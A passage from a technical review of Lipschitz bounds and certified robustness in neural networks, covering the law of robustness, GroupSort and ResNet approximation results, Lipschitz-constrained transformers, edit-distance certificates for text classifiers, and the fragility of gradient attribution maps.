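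In the Euclidean norm, a different argument shows that a ReLU network can't represent |x| if every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1. Brau and colleagues credit this result to Anil, Lucas and Grosse. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so no layer could shorten a small change as it passes through. A ReLU shortens the change if it switches off any unit that the change affects, so all those units would have to stay on for every x. The network would then be linear, and its slope couldn't switch from −1 to 1.

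These theorems limit what the product bound can certify, not what ReLU networks can compute. A bound that takes the ReLUs' on/off patterns into account, as SeqLip does, gives exactly 1 for the two-ReLU network. Huster and colleagues trained a two-layer digit classifier with a penalty on a bound of this kind, and they certified more robustness for it than for a classifier trained with a penalty on the product bound. The first classifier's variability along one line through the input space was more than 2k, so no network with a product bound of k could have represented the same function.

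Their other experiments on MNIST also suggest that the product bound is too restrictive. With 500 hidden units, strengthening the penalty on the bound at first extended the range of certified perturbations, but beyond a certain strength it reduced clean accuracy without extending that range further. The same happened on the training images, which points to underfitting rather than overfitting. Extra layers helped only slightly.

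### The law of robustness

Another argument concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly can take far more parameters than fitting it at all. Suppose there are n training examples with d input dimensions, and a model f with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning the average variance that remains in a label once the input is known. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

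Lip(f) ≥ C × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The examples are independent, and each label is a single number between −1 and 1.
- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is greater than zero.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change to them has a limited effect on the output.
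- The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of the inputs is almost always close to its average. For any function with a Lipschitz constant of L, the probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c depends on the distribution. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the probability of a deviation of 0.5 is less than 10⁻⁴². With L = 28 the formula gives more than 1, so it rules nothing out. Gaussian inputs with an average squared length of 1 satisfy the condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere.

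The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, each 1 or −1, and the model has to fit them perfectly. Isoperimetry prevents a single function with Lipschitz constant L from equalling 1 on a sizeable share of the inputs and −1 on another, so at least one of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Many examples carry each label, so the chance that the function fits all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

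When p is close to n, the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d. To keep it constant as the data grow, p must be of order nd. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for inputs such as points on a sphere, by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. The bound therefore can't be improved by much when p is of order nd.

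Bubeck and Sellke call applying their theorem to real images highly speculative, partly because images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Using effective dimensions between 15 and 150, they estimate that a robust MNIST model needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest LipNeXt model has two billion.

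The theorem applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. A model can predict well without memorising noise, so the theorem does not imply that a smooth model must be inaccurate on new data. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level might avoid the need for a large model. If the labels have no noise, a small and smooth model may fit them perfectly.

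Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models stay fragile however many parameters they have.

Later theorems show that the bound depends on the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry, and as Peter notes, the lower bound then no longer depends on d and shrinks to about ε√(n/p). Peter keeps the original rate under a weaker condition on the inputs. He also describes a classification version by von Berg and colleagues (2026), in which the average distance to the decision boundary is at most about p/(n√d) when a classifier fits all its training labels. Here p is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers and must be at least n. Keeping that distance constant requires p to grow like n√d instead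 of nd.

### Networks that can represent any 1-Lipschitz function

Huster and colleagues ended their paper by calling for networks that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and still have a tight bound. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that GroupSort networks can do this to any desired accuracy. As *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) states the theorem, for any Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set and any margin of error, some norm-constrained GroupSort network is within that margin of the function at every point.

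The proof uses the fact that sorting two numbers gives their maximum and minimum, and neither operation increases the Lipschitz constant. Let f be the function to approximate:

1. For any two points x and y, choose a simple function from the family that equals f at both. One exists because f itself changes no faster than the constant allows.
2. Keep x fixed and take the minimum of these functions over many choices of y. The result equals f at x and is nowhere much above f.
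3. Repeat this for many choices of x and take the maximum of the results. This function is nowhere much above f and nowhere much below it.

Brau and colleagues point out that the theorem uses the max norm and does not immediately extend to the Euclidean norm. The theorem also allows any number of layers, and *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that nobody had yet proved such a result for networks of fixed depth. The same paper reports that replacing ReLU with GroupSort had little or no effect on accuracy in Anil and colleagues' experiments.

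Residual connections let 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks approximate functions they otherwise could not. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. They also consider a larger family of networks that includes GroupSort, for which layers of width d + 3 are enough when there are d inputs.

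Both theorems cover only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for several outputs. A classifier could still use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class score. The difference between two scores would then have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. For a margin M, the certified radius would be M/2 instead of M/√2, so the lack of a theorem for several outputs reduces the radius by at most about 29%.

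### Matching a decision boundary

A classifier's accuracy depends only on where its decision boundaries lie, not on how steep its scores are. Dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by 1,000, as in the earlier example, therefore makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller without reducing its accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) builds on the same point to argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can match any decision boundary.

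For two classes, the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, is a better score. If two points are on the same side, their distances to the boundary can't differ by more than the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of that line. The signed distance is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the same predictions as the original classifier. Brau and colleagues note that it also gives the largest possible certificate, since the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

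Matching the boundary preserves accuracy but doesn't make the certificates large. If an accurate classifier's boundary passes very close to the images, its certificates will all be small. An accurate classifier can have large certificates only if images of different classes are far enough apart.

Huster and colleagues proved that distance between classes is also sufficient for a finite set of examples. If every two examples from different classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies all the examples correctly and keeps its predictions under every perturbation shorter than c/2. The function is 1 or −1 at each example, depending on the class, and changes linearly to zero at a distance of c/2 from the example.

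They also measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. For 95% of images, the Euclidean distance is at least 4.58 on CIFAR-10 and 4.06 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 distance allows a radius of half that, 2.29, which is about 16 times the standard test radius of 36/255. In the max norm, the distances are at least 0.392 on CIFAR-10 and 0.980 on MNIST.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) similarly shows that small local Lipschitz constants are enough to classify well-separated data robustly, and that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on common image datasets.

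Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant can certify any finite set of points that local constants can. Their proof relies on the same kind of separation. If a classifier is robust within ε of two points and gives them different labels, the points must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the two regions would overlap. They then assign every location the label of its nearest point and let the score grow linearly with distance from the boundary between labels. The slope is the same everywhere, so the local and global constants are equal.

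These constructions show that suitable functions exist for images in the dataset, but those functions may do badly on new images. Huster and colleagues expect theirs to generalise poorly. It returns zero, and so predicts no class, for any new image more than c/2 from every training image. The distances also come from a finite sample, and a larger sample could contain closer images from different classes.

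### What training finds

Leino and colleagues measured how close GloRo training comes to the ideal of equal local and global constants. They compared the upper bound used for the certificates, the steepest slope an optimiser could find anywhere, and the average of the steepest slopes it found near each test image.

| Dataset | Upper bound | Steepest slope found | Average near test images | Average as share of bound |
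|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 6% |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound was of the order of ten million, while the average slope near the test images was about 96, so the slope as a share of the bound was close to zero. Training with a global bound made the slopes far more even, though not as even as in the construction. Some of the remaining gap may come from the optimiser, which can miss the steepest slope. Leino and colleagues suggest that a tight local bound could still certify more images.

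In *LiST* (July 2026), Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues measured the accuracy lost at different Lipschitz constants by training versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the constant limited to a value L between 1 and 128. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks, here with perturbations of up to 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

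| Limit L | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified at 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| None | 93.0 | 0.3 | – | 4.7 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved every measure, so with this loss a limit of 1 reduces accuracy without improving robustness. Across the larger limits in the table, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. At L = 128, the network withstood AutoAttack on about a third of the images but certified fewer than 1%, even at a much smaller radius. The limit is therefore probably far above the network's actual slopes near most images.

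The poor result at L = 1 is consistent with Béthune and colleagues' argument, because the experiment also fixes the temperature of the loss at 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/32 has the same effect as multiplying the Lipschitz constant by 32, so the network with L = 32 is equivalent to a 1-Lipschitz network trained at that temperature. At a temperature of 1, the small margins of a 1-Lipschitz network keep the loss high even on images it classifies correctly, whereas L = 32 allows margins 32 times as large.

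Béthune and colleagues conclude that the loss determines the balance between accuracy and robustness. Results from LiST, Chiron and colleagues' method, support this. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then divides the Lipschitz limit L by T. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, varying by less than 3% between runs with starting values from 0.01 to 10. This gave 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. When they added an offset to the loss to require larger margins, clean accuracy fell to 76.9% and certified accuracy rose to 63.1%, slightly higher than with the best fixed limit in the table.

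Even with the loosest limit, clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the unconstrained network's. The constrained networks also used a modified architecture, so the loss alone may not explain this difference.

The amount of training data also matters. Huster and colleagues' small ReLU networks underfitted in 2018, but the much larger LipNeXt overfitted on CIFAR-10 until Hu and colleagues added generated images. As mentioned earlier, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2025) reports that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. If the 5% means percentage points, gaining ten points takes four times as many images.

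LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With 512 million parameters and generated images in its training data, it reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly matching the 93.0% of Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained ResNet-18. The comparison favours LipNeXt, because the ResNet-18 is far smaller and was trained without generated images. Still, it shows that a network with a constant of 1 can reach about 93%.

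## Lipschitz bounds for transformers

The product bound doesn't work for standard transformers, the networks behind large language models, because it needs every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention, the standard form of attention in transformers, doesn't have one.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector called its embedding. Self-attention combines information across tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key, and a softmax turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

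### An example with three tokens

Suppose each token is a single number, all the weight matrices equal 1, and there are three tokens: 0, a and −a. The attention weight of token i on token j is proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). Since the first token is 0, its product with every token is 0, so its three attention weights are all 1/3. The first output is therefore the average of the tokens, which is 0.

If the first token rises slightly, its weights shift towards a and away from −a. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

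1/3 + (0² + a² + a²)/3 = (1 + 2a²)/3.

The 1/3 is the first token's own share of the average, and the other term is the variance of the three tokens. At a = 10 the derivative is 67, and raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8. At a = 100 the derivative is 6,667, and it grows without limit as a increases, so no L works for all inputs.

Kim and colleagues extend this argument to vectors and to every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm and the max norm. The argument still holds when the queries and keys have biases. Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies tokens by each other. A large token magnifies a small change in another token's query, and then magnifies the resulting change in weights again when it enters the average. The softmax isn't the cause, since Luo and colleagues give it a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

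### Bounding the size of the tokens

Attention has a finite constant if no token can be longer than some limit R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n such tokens the constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. For three single-number tokens with R = 10 and weights of 1, this gives about 624, roughly nine times the slope of 67 in the example. The bound grows with the square of R and with the square root of the number of tokens.

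The √n factor is unavoidable at realistic lengths. When every token gives nearly all its attention to the same token, moving that token by a small distance d moves all n outputs by about d, so the whole output sequence moves by about √n·d in Euclidean distance.

Castin and colleagues measured local constants of attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In the language model BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the passage length, so a passage sixteen times as long had about twice the constant. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew faster, like √n. In the trained GPT-2, the constant could grow even faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained model's tokens also seemed to change in size with the length of the passage.

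Standard transformers already keep the inputs to attention bounded by normalising each token's vector with a layer such as LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. However, *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that LayerNorm isn't Lipschitz, because its Jacobian grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Kim and colleagues say that it is. The disagreement probably comes from a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that software adds to the variance before taking the square root. Adding it makes LayerNorm Lipschitz, but the Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1/√10⁻⁵, or about 316, and a product bound would include that factor for every such layer.

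### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with a squared distance, so that a token attends most to tokens whose keys are close to its query. In the scalar example, token i gives token j a weight proportional to e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²). At a = 10, the two outer tokens get almost no weight, and the derivative falls from 67 to about 1. For any value of a, it is at most about 1.65.

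The query and key matrices must be the same, or the layer again has no finite Lipschitz constant. When they are the same, each token's query equals its own key, so distant tokens can't dominate its attention weights.

For three scalar tokens with weights of 1, their theorem gives a Euclidean bound of about 4.9 that holds for inputs of any size. The bound grows with the number of tokens n, roughly like √n·log n in the Euclidean norm and log n in the max norm.

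Kim and colleagues tested how these constraints affect performance by training transformers to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The score is the average negative log-likelihood on new text, where lower is better. With a fixed learning rate, dot-product attention reached 1.017 with 8 layers but failed to train with more than 10. Distance-based attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers. A stricter version, which divides each attention layer by its bound, reached 1.029 with 16 layers. The constraints worsened the score much more with only two layers, where dot-product attention reached 1.061, distance-based attention 1.168 and the stricter version 1.246. Kim and colleagues wanted invertible layers and constrained only the attention, so these models have no robustness certificates.

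### LipsFormer's replacements

Qi and colleagues replace every part of a vision transformer that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. They replace LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For vectors with D entries, its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), which is almost 1 when D is large. Their attention divides each query, key and value by its length, so the dot products can't exceed 1 however large the tokens are. They add a small number ε under the square root in the formula for length, which keeps the division well defined near zero. They also multiply each block's output by a small factor, such as 0.1, before adding it to the block's input.

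The result is Lipschitz, but the proven bound is very large. For n tokens, the main term of the bound for one attention layer is

2n(n − 1)ντ‖W_K‖/√ε,

where W_K is the key matrix and ν and τ are scaling factors. With 128 tokens, ν = 1, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and a key matrix of norm 1, this is about 390 million.

Qi and colleagues used these changes to stabilise training. Their LipsFormer networks trained without the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start, and reached 82.7% and 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet. LipNeXt reached only 57.0%, but it avoids attention and certifies its predictions. LipsFormer sets the norms of its weight matrices only at the start of training, so they can grow afterwards.

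### Enforcing a bound throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They measure a vector by its RMS length, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and a sequence by the largest RMS length among its tokens. Their constants are therefore not directly comparable with the Euclidean ones above.

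One way they limit the norms is spectral normalisation. Another is a method they call spectral soft cap, which applies two steps in turn:

W ← W − αWWᵀW, then W ← W + αWWᵀW.

Like the Parseval correction, these steps act on each singular value separately. Suppose the limit is 1 and a training step has raised the largest singular value to 1.1. With α = 0.159, the two steps bring it back to 1.00, while a singular value of 0.3 stays at 0.2998. Spectral normalisation would shrink the smaller value to 0.27. To choose α in advance, one has to know how much a training step can raise the norm, which is possible with Muon, an optimiser whose steps have a known maximum spectral norm, but not with the more common AdamW. With Muon, ordinary weight decay at a rate of λ also keeps the norm from exceeding 1/λ.

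They also change the architecture. They remove layer normalisation, and each residual connection takes a weighted average of a block's input and output instead of their sum. Attention divides the dot products by the number of entries in a query instead of its square root. Its constant, apart from the weight matrices, is then at most

max(1, ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are the largest RMS lengths among the values, queries and keys. If none of these exceeds 1, neither does the constant.

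A small transformer with 2 million parameters predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The results were very different for transformers with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text. The last column gives the largest number in any activation.

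| Method | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

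With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the transformer was about half as accurate as the standard one. Matching the standard transformer's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Without a limit on the weights, the modified architecture failed to train.

The bound becomes so large because attention's bound grows with the square of the largest possible input size, and the calculation multiplies these bounds across 24 blocks. Without normalisation layers, the limit on input size also rises from layer to layer. When weight norms can reach 16, a single fully connected block can raise it about tenfold. The measured activations were tiny compared with these limits, so the network operates far from this worst case. As with AlexNet, though, there is no lower estimate of the true constant to compare with the bound.

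Some of the bounds may also be slightly too low. The formula for the fully connected blocks divides by 1.1289 to account for the activation function, but the network already scales that function to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. If all the weight norms are 1, this lowers the bound by about 6%. Spectral normalisation with two rounds of power iteration also let the norms exceed their limit by around 10%. For LipsFormer, Newhouse and colleagues set n to 128, the size of an attention head, but n in the theorem is the number of tokens. The figure of 10¹³⁰ is therefore too low for texts longer than 128 tokens.

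They tested resistance to attack only on small fully connected image classifiers. Two of these had the same clean accuracy of about 45%, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. They did not report certified radii for the transformers.

### Why a radius around an embedding says little about text

Unlike an image, a text can't change by a tiny amount. A small ball around a token's embedding usually contains no other token's embedding, so a certificate for that ball covers no other text.

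To be useful, a certificate must cover the distance from one token's embedding to another's, and even a Lipschitz bound of 10 is too large for this. Newhouse and colleagues limit embeddings to an RMS length of 1, so replacing one token with another can move the input by up to 2, and the bound then lets the scores move by up to 20. In the worst case this rules out nothing, because the activations in that model have an RMS length of at most 1 and it scales its final scores by 8, so two sets of scores can hardly differ by more than 16 anyway.

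Insertions are harder still. Adding one letter near the start of a sentence shifts everything after it and changes the length of the input, so the Euclidean distance between the two versions is undefined.

### Certificates for a number of edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid this problem by switching to the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1.

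If each edit changes the gap between two class scores by at most G, and the gap is now M, the prediction stays the same for up to M/G edits, rounded down. For example, a gap of 2.3 with G = 1 guarantees the prediction against two edits. With more than two classes, the certified number of edits is the smallest such number across all the rival classes.

To find G, they multiply the constants of the layers, as in the ordinary product bound. The inner layers produce sequences of vectors, not characters, so they need a distance that works for both. They use the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. The constants are then simple to compute:

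- For the embedding layer, the constant is the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the filter's matrices, one for each position the filter covers.
- For the last layer, it is the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

The network sums its features over all positions before the last layer, so shifting the rest of the sentence by one place does not in itself change the scores.

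Training keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1. On AG-News, a set of news articles divided equally among four topics, the method certified 38.80% of articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. It was about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. These guarantees are weak, because a classifier that gave every article the same topic would be right on 25% of them and certified against any number of edits.

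Abad Rocamora and colleagues use convolutional networks. They believe their approach can extend to more complex models, but a transformer would need a bound on attention under the ERP distance. A single inserted character can change the attention weights at every position.

### What was certified for transformers by late 2026

Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier methods by Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) that certify transformers against a narrower kind of change, swapping words for synonyms. These methods track the range of values that each number in the network can take, rather than using a Lipschitz constant. They need a short list of allowed substitutes for each word, because if any word could replace any other, the ranges would cover every sentence of the same length and the proof would fail. They also can't handle insertions or deletions.

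Randomised smoothing can certify text classifiers against edits, whatever their architecture. *CERT-ED* (2024) does this by deleting tokens at random and averaging the predictions. Suppose it deletes each token with a probability of 0.9. If an attacker replaces two tokens, both are deleted with a probability of 0.81, and the classifier then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 0.19. As with images, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

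Researchers have also begun to design transformers for Lipschitz certificates. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* and *LipshiFT*. Menon, Franco and Günnemann presented LipshiFT, a vision transformer based on shifts like LipNeXt, in 2025. For language, none of the work described here bounds a transformer under a distance between texts. Newhouse and colleagues bounded a transformer without using such a distance, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues used one for models without attention layers.

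## Small input changes that alter gradient explanations

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's scores can change when its input changes, but a gradient explanation depends on the slope of the scores, which can change much faster. Two groups of researchers showed that tiny changes to an image can rearrange its attribution map while the prediction, and even the underlying scores, stay almost the same. Limiting the spectral norms of the weights also limits how fast the gradient changes, but only if the activation functions are smooth.

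### Attacks on attribution maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked three attribution methods: the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes importance backwards through the layers, based on how much each neuron's activity differs from its activity on a reference image.

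The tests used 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The label never changed, and the confidence hardly changed. Even with random noise of this size, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000. (If the photographs have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 2%.) Perturbations designed to disturb the map changed it far more, and could also move the importance to a chosen place. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved it to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, and explanations for the small images of CIFAR-10 were more resistant than those for ImageNet images.

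Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most. They used 200 test photographs of roses and sunflowers. When they changed pixel values by up to 8 levels, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could make an attribution map resemble almost any picture they chose. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a photograph of a cat, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and three that use special rules to pass importance backwards (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution).

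For each method, they perturbed 100 ImageNet photographs and measured the effect on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The explanation maps for the perturbed images closely matched their targets, and the perturbations were hardly visible. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001. The attack on the gradient method worked about equally well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

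Neither group concluded that the attribution methods produce wrong results. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at the image it was computed for, and that the two maps differ because this sensitivity differs between the two images. Making the maps stable therefore requires changing the network or explaining something other than its exact gradient.

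### Why a bound on the scores does not prevent this

The gradient of a score can't be longer than the score's Lipschitz constant L, so the gradients at two inputs can differ by at most 2L. They differ by that much when both have length L and point in opposite directions. The limit is the same however close the inputs are, so under this bound the explanation could reverse completely between neighbouring images.

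A one-dimensional function reaches the limit:

f(x) = ε sin(x/ε).

The function f(x) = ε sin(x/ε) has slope cos(x/ε), which always lies between −1 and 1, so f is 1-Lipschitz for every positive ε. The slope is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = πε, but the output is 0 at both points. If ε is 0.001, the gradient explanation reverses over a distance of about 0.003, while the output never exceeds 0.001.

A certificate that the prediction is stable does not rule out the gradient reversal. Suppose the difference between two class scores is 10 + f(x), with Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 0 the difference is 10, so no input change smaller than 10 can alter the prediction, but the gradient changes sign within 0.003 of that point.

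The Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which is separate from that of f, limits how much the gradient can change for a given input change. The second derivative of the sine example is −sin(x/ε)/ε, so its gradient has a constant of 1/ε, or 1,000 when ε is 0.001. As ε shrinks, this constant grows without limit while the constant of f stays at 1.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) also defines the robustness of an attribution as the attribution's own Lipschitz constant, and uses the 2L limit in its discussion. According to one of its theorems, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient map is at most proportional to L, but the sine function is a counterexample. Two gradients differ by at most 2L, but the constant depends on that difference divided by the distance between the inputs, which can be arbitrarily small.

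ReLU networks are worse still, because their gradients jump. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

When x₁ is fixed at 0.01 and x₂ is between −0.01 and 0.01, both ReLUs are on and the gradient is (1.41, 0), so the second input has no importance. Just below x₂ = −0.01, the first ReLU switches off and the gradient becomes (0.71, −0.71), which gives the two inputs equal importance. The output barely changes across this boundary, but the gradient changes by a vector of length 1 over an arbitrarily small distance. The gradient therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the function has a Lipschitz constant of √2.

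### Where the spectral norm matters

With smooth activations, the weights do limit how fast the gradient changes. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w·φ(Wx), where w holds the output weights and φ applies the activation function to each unit. If zᵢ is the input to hidden unit i, the gradient of f is Wᵀ times the vector with entries wᵢφ′(zᵢ). Differentiating again gives the Hessian with respect to the input:

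H = WᵀDW,

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries wᵢφ″(zᵢ). Multiplying a vector by W stretches it by at most ‖W‖. Multiplying by D stretches it by at most the largest entry of D in absolute value, and multiplying by Wᵀ by at most ‖W‖ again. Therefore

‖H‖ ≤ ‖W‖² × max|wᵢ| × max|φ″|.

If K is the right-hand side, then adding up tiny steps along a straight line, as in the argument for the Jacobian, shows that

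‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

The usual smooth replacement for ReLU is softplus, φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, where β sets how sharply it bends. Its slope is the sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). Its second derivative is φ″(z) = βs(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of β/4 at z = 0, where s = ½.

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound on curvature goes to infinity. The largest gap between softplus and ReLU is ln 2/β, or 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.0007 for β = 1,000. Both versions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but max|φ″| is 2.5 for β = 10 and 250 for β = 1,000.

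If softplus replaces ReLU in the earlier network for |x|, the slope is tanh(βx/2) and the Lipschitz constant is 1 for every β. Both output weights are 1 and ‖W‖² = 2, so K = β/2, which equals the second derivative at x = 0. Moving x from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the slope from −0.05 to 0.05 if β = 1, and from almost −1 to almost 1 if β = 100.

Shrinking the output weights w does not stabilise a saliency map, because it reduces the gradient and the curvature by the same factor. The relative importance of the pixels therefore changes just as fast as before. Similarly, shrinking a classifier's scores reduces its Lipschitz constant but leaves its adversarial examples unchanged.

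### Deeper networks

Each activation layer of a deep network adds its own curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound on the Hessian in 2020 that adds up these contributions. They state it with Frobenius norms, but the same argument works for the spectral norm of the Hessian if we use the spectral norms of the weights. With n layers and softplus after each one, the bound is

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) × the sum over m = 1, …, n of (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_m‖)² × ‖W_{m+1}‖ × … × ‖W_n‖.

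The norms of the layers up to m appear squared because these layers carry the change in the input forward to layer m and then carry the resulting change in slope back to the input.

For a network with ten layers and β = 10, the bound is 10 × 2.5 = 25 if every spectral norm is 1, as with accurate spectral normalisation. If every norm is 2, the bound rises to about 5.2 million, while the product bound on the function itself is only 1,024. Spectral norms therefore affect the stability of gradients even more than that of scores, provided that β is finite.

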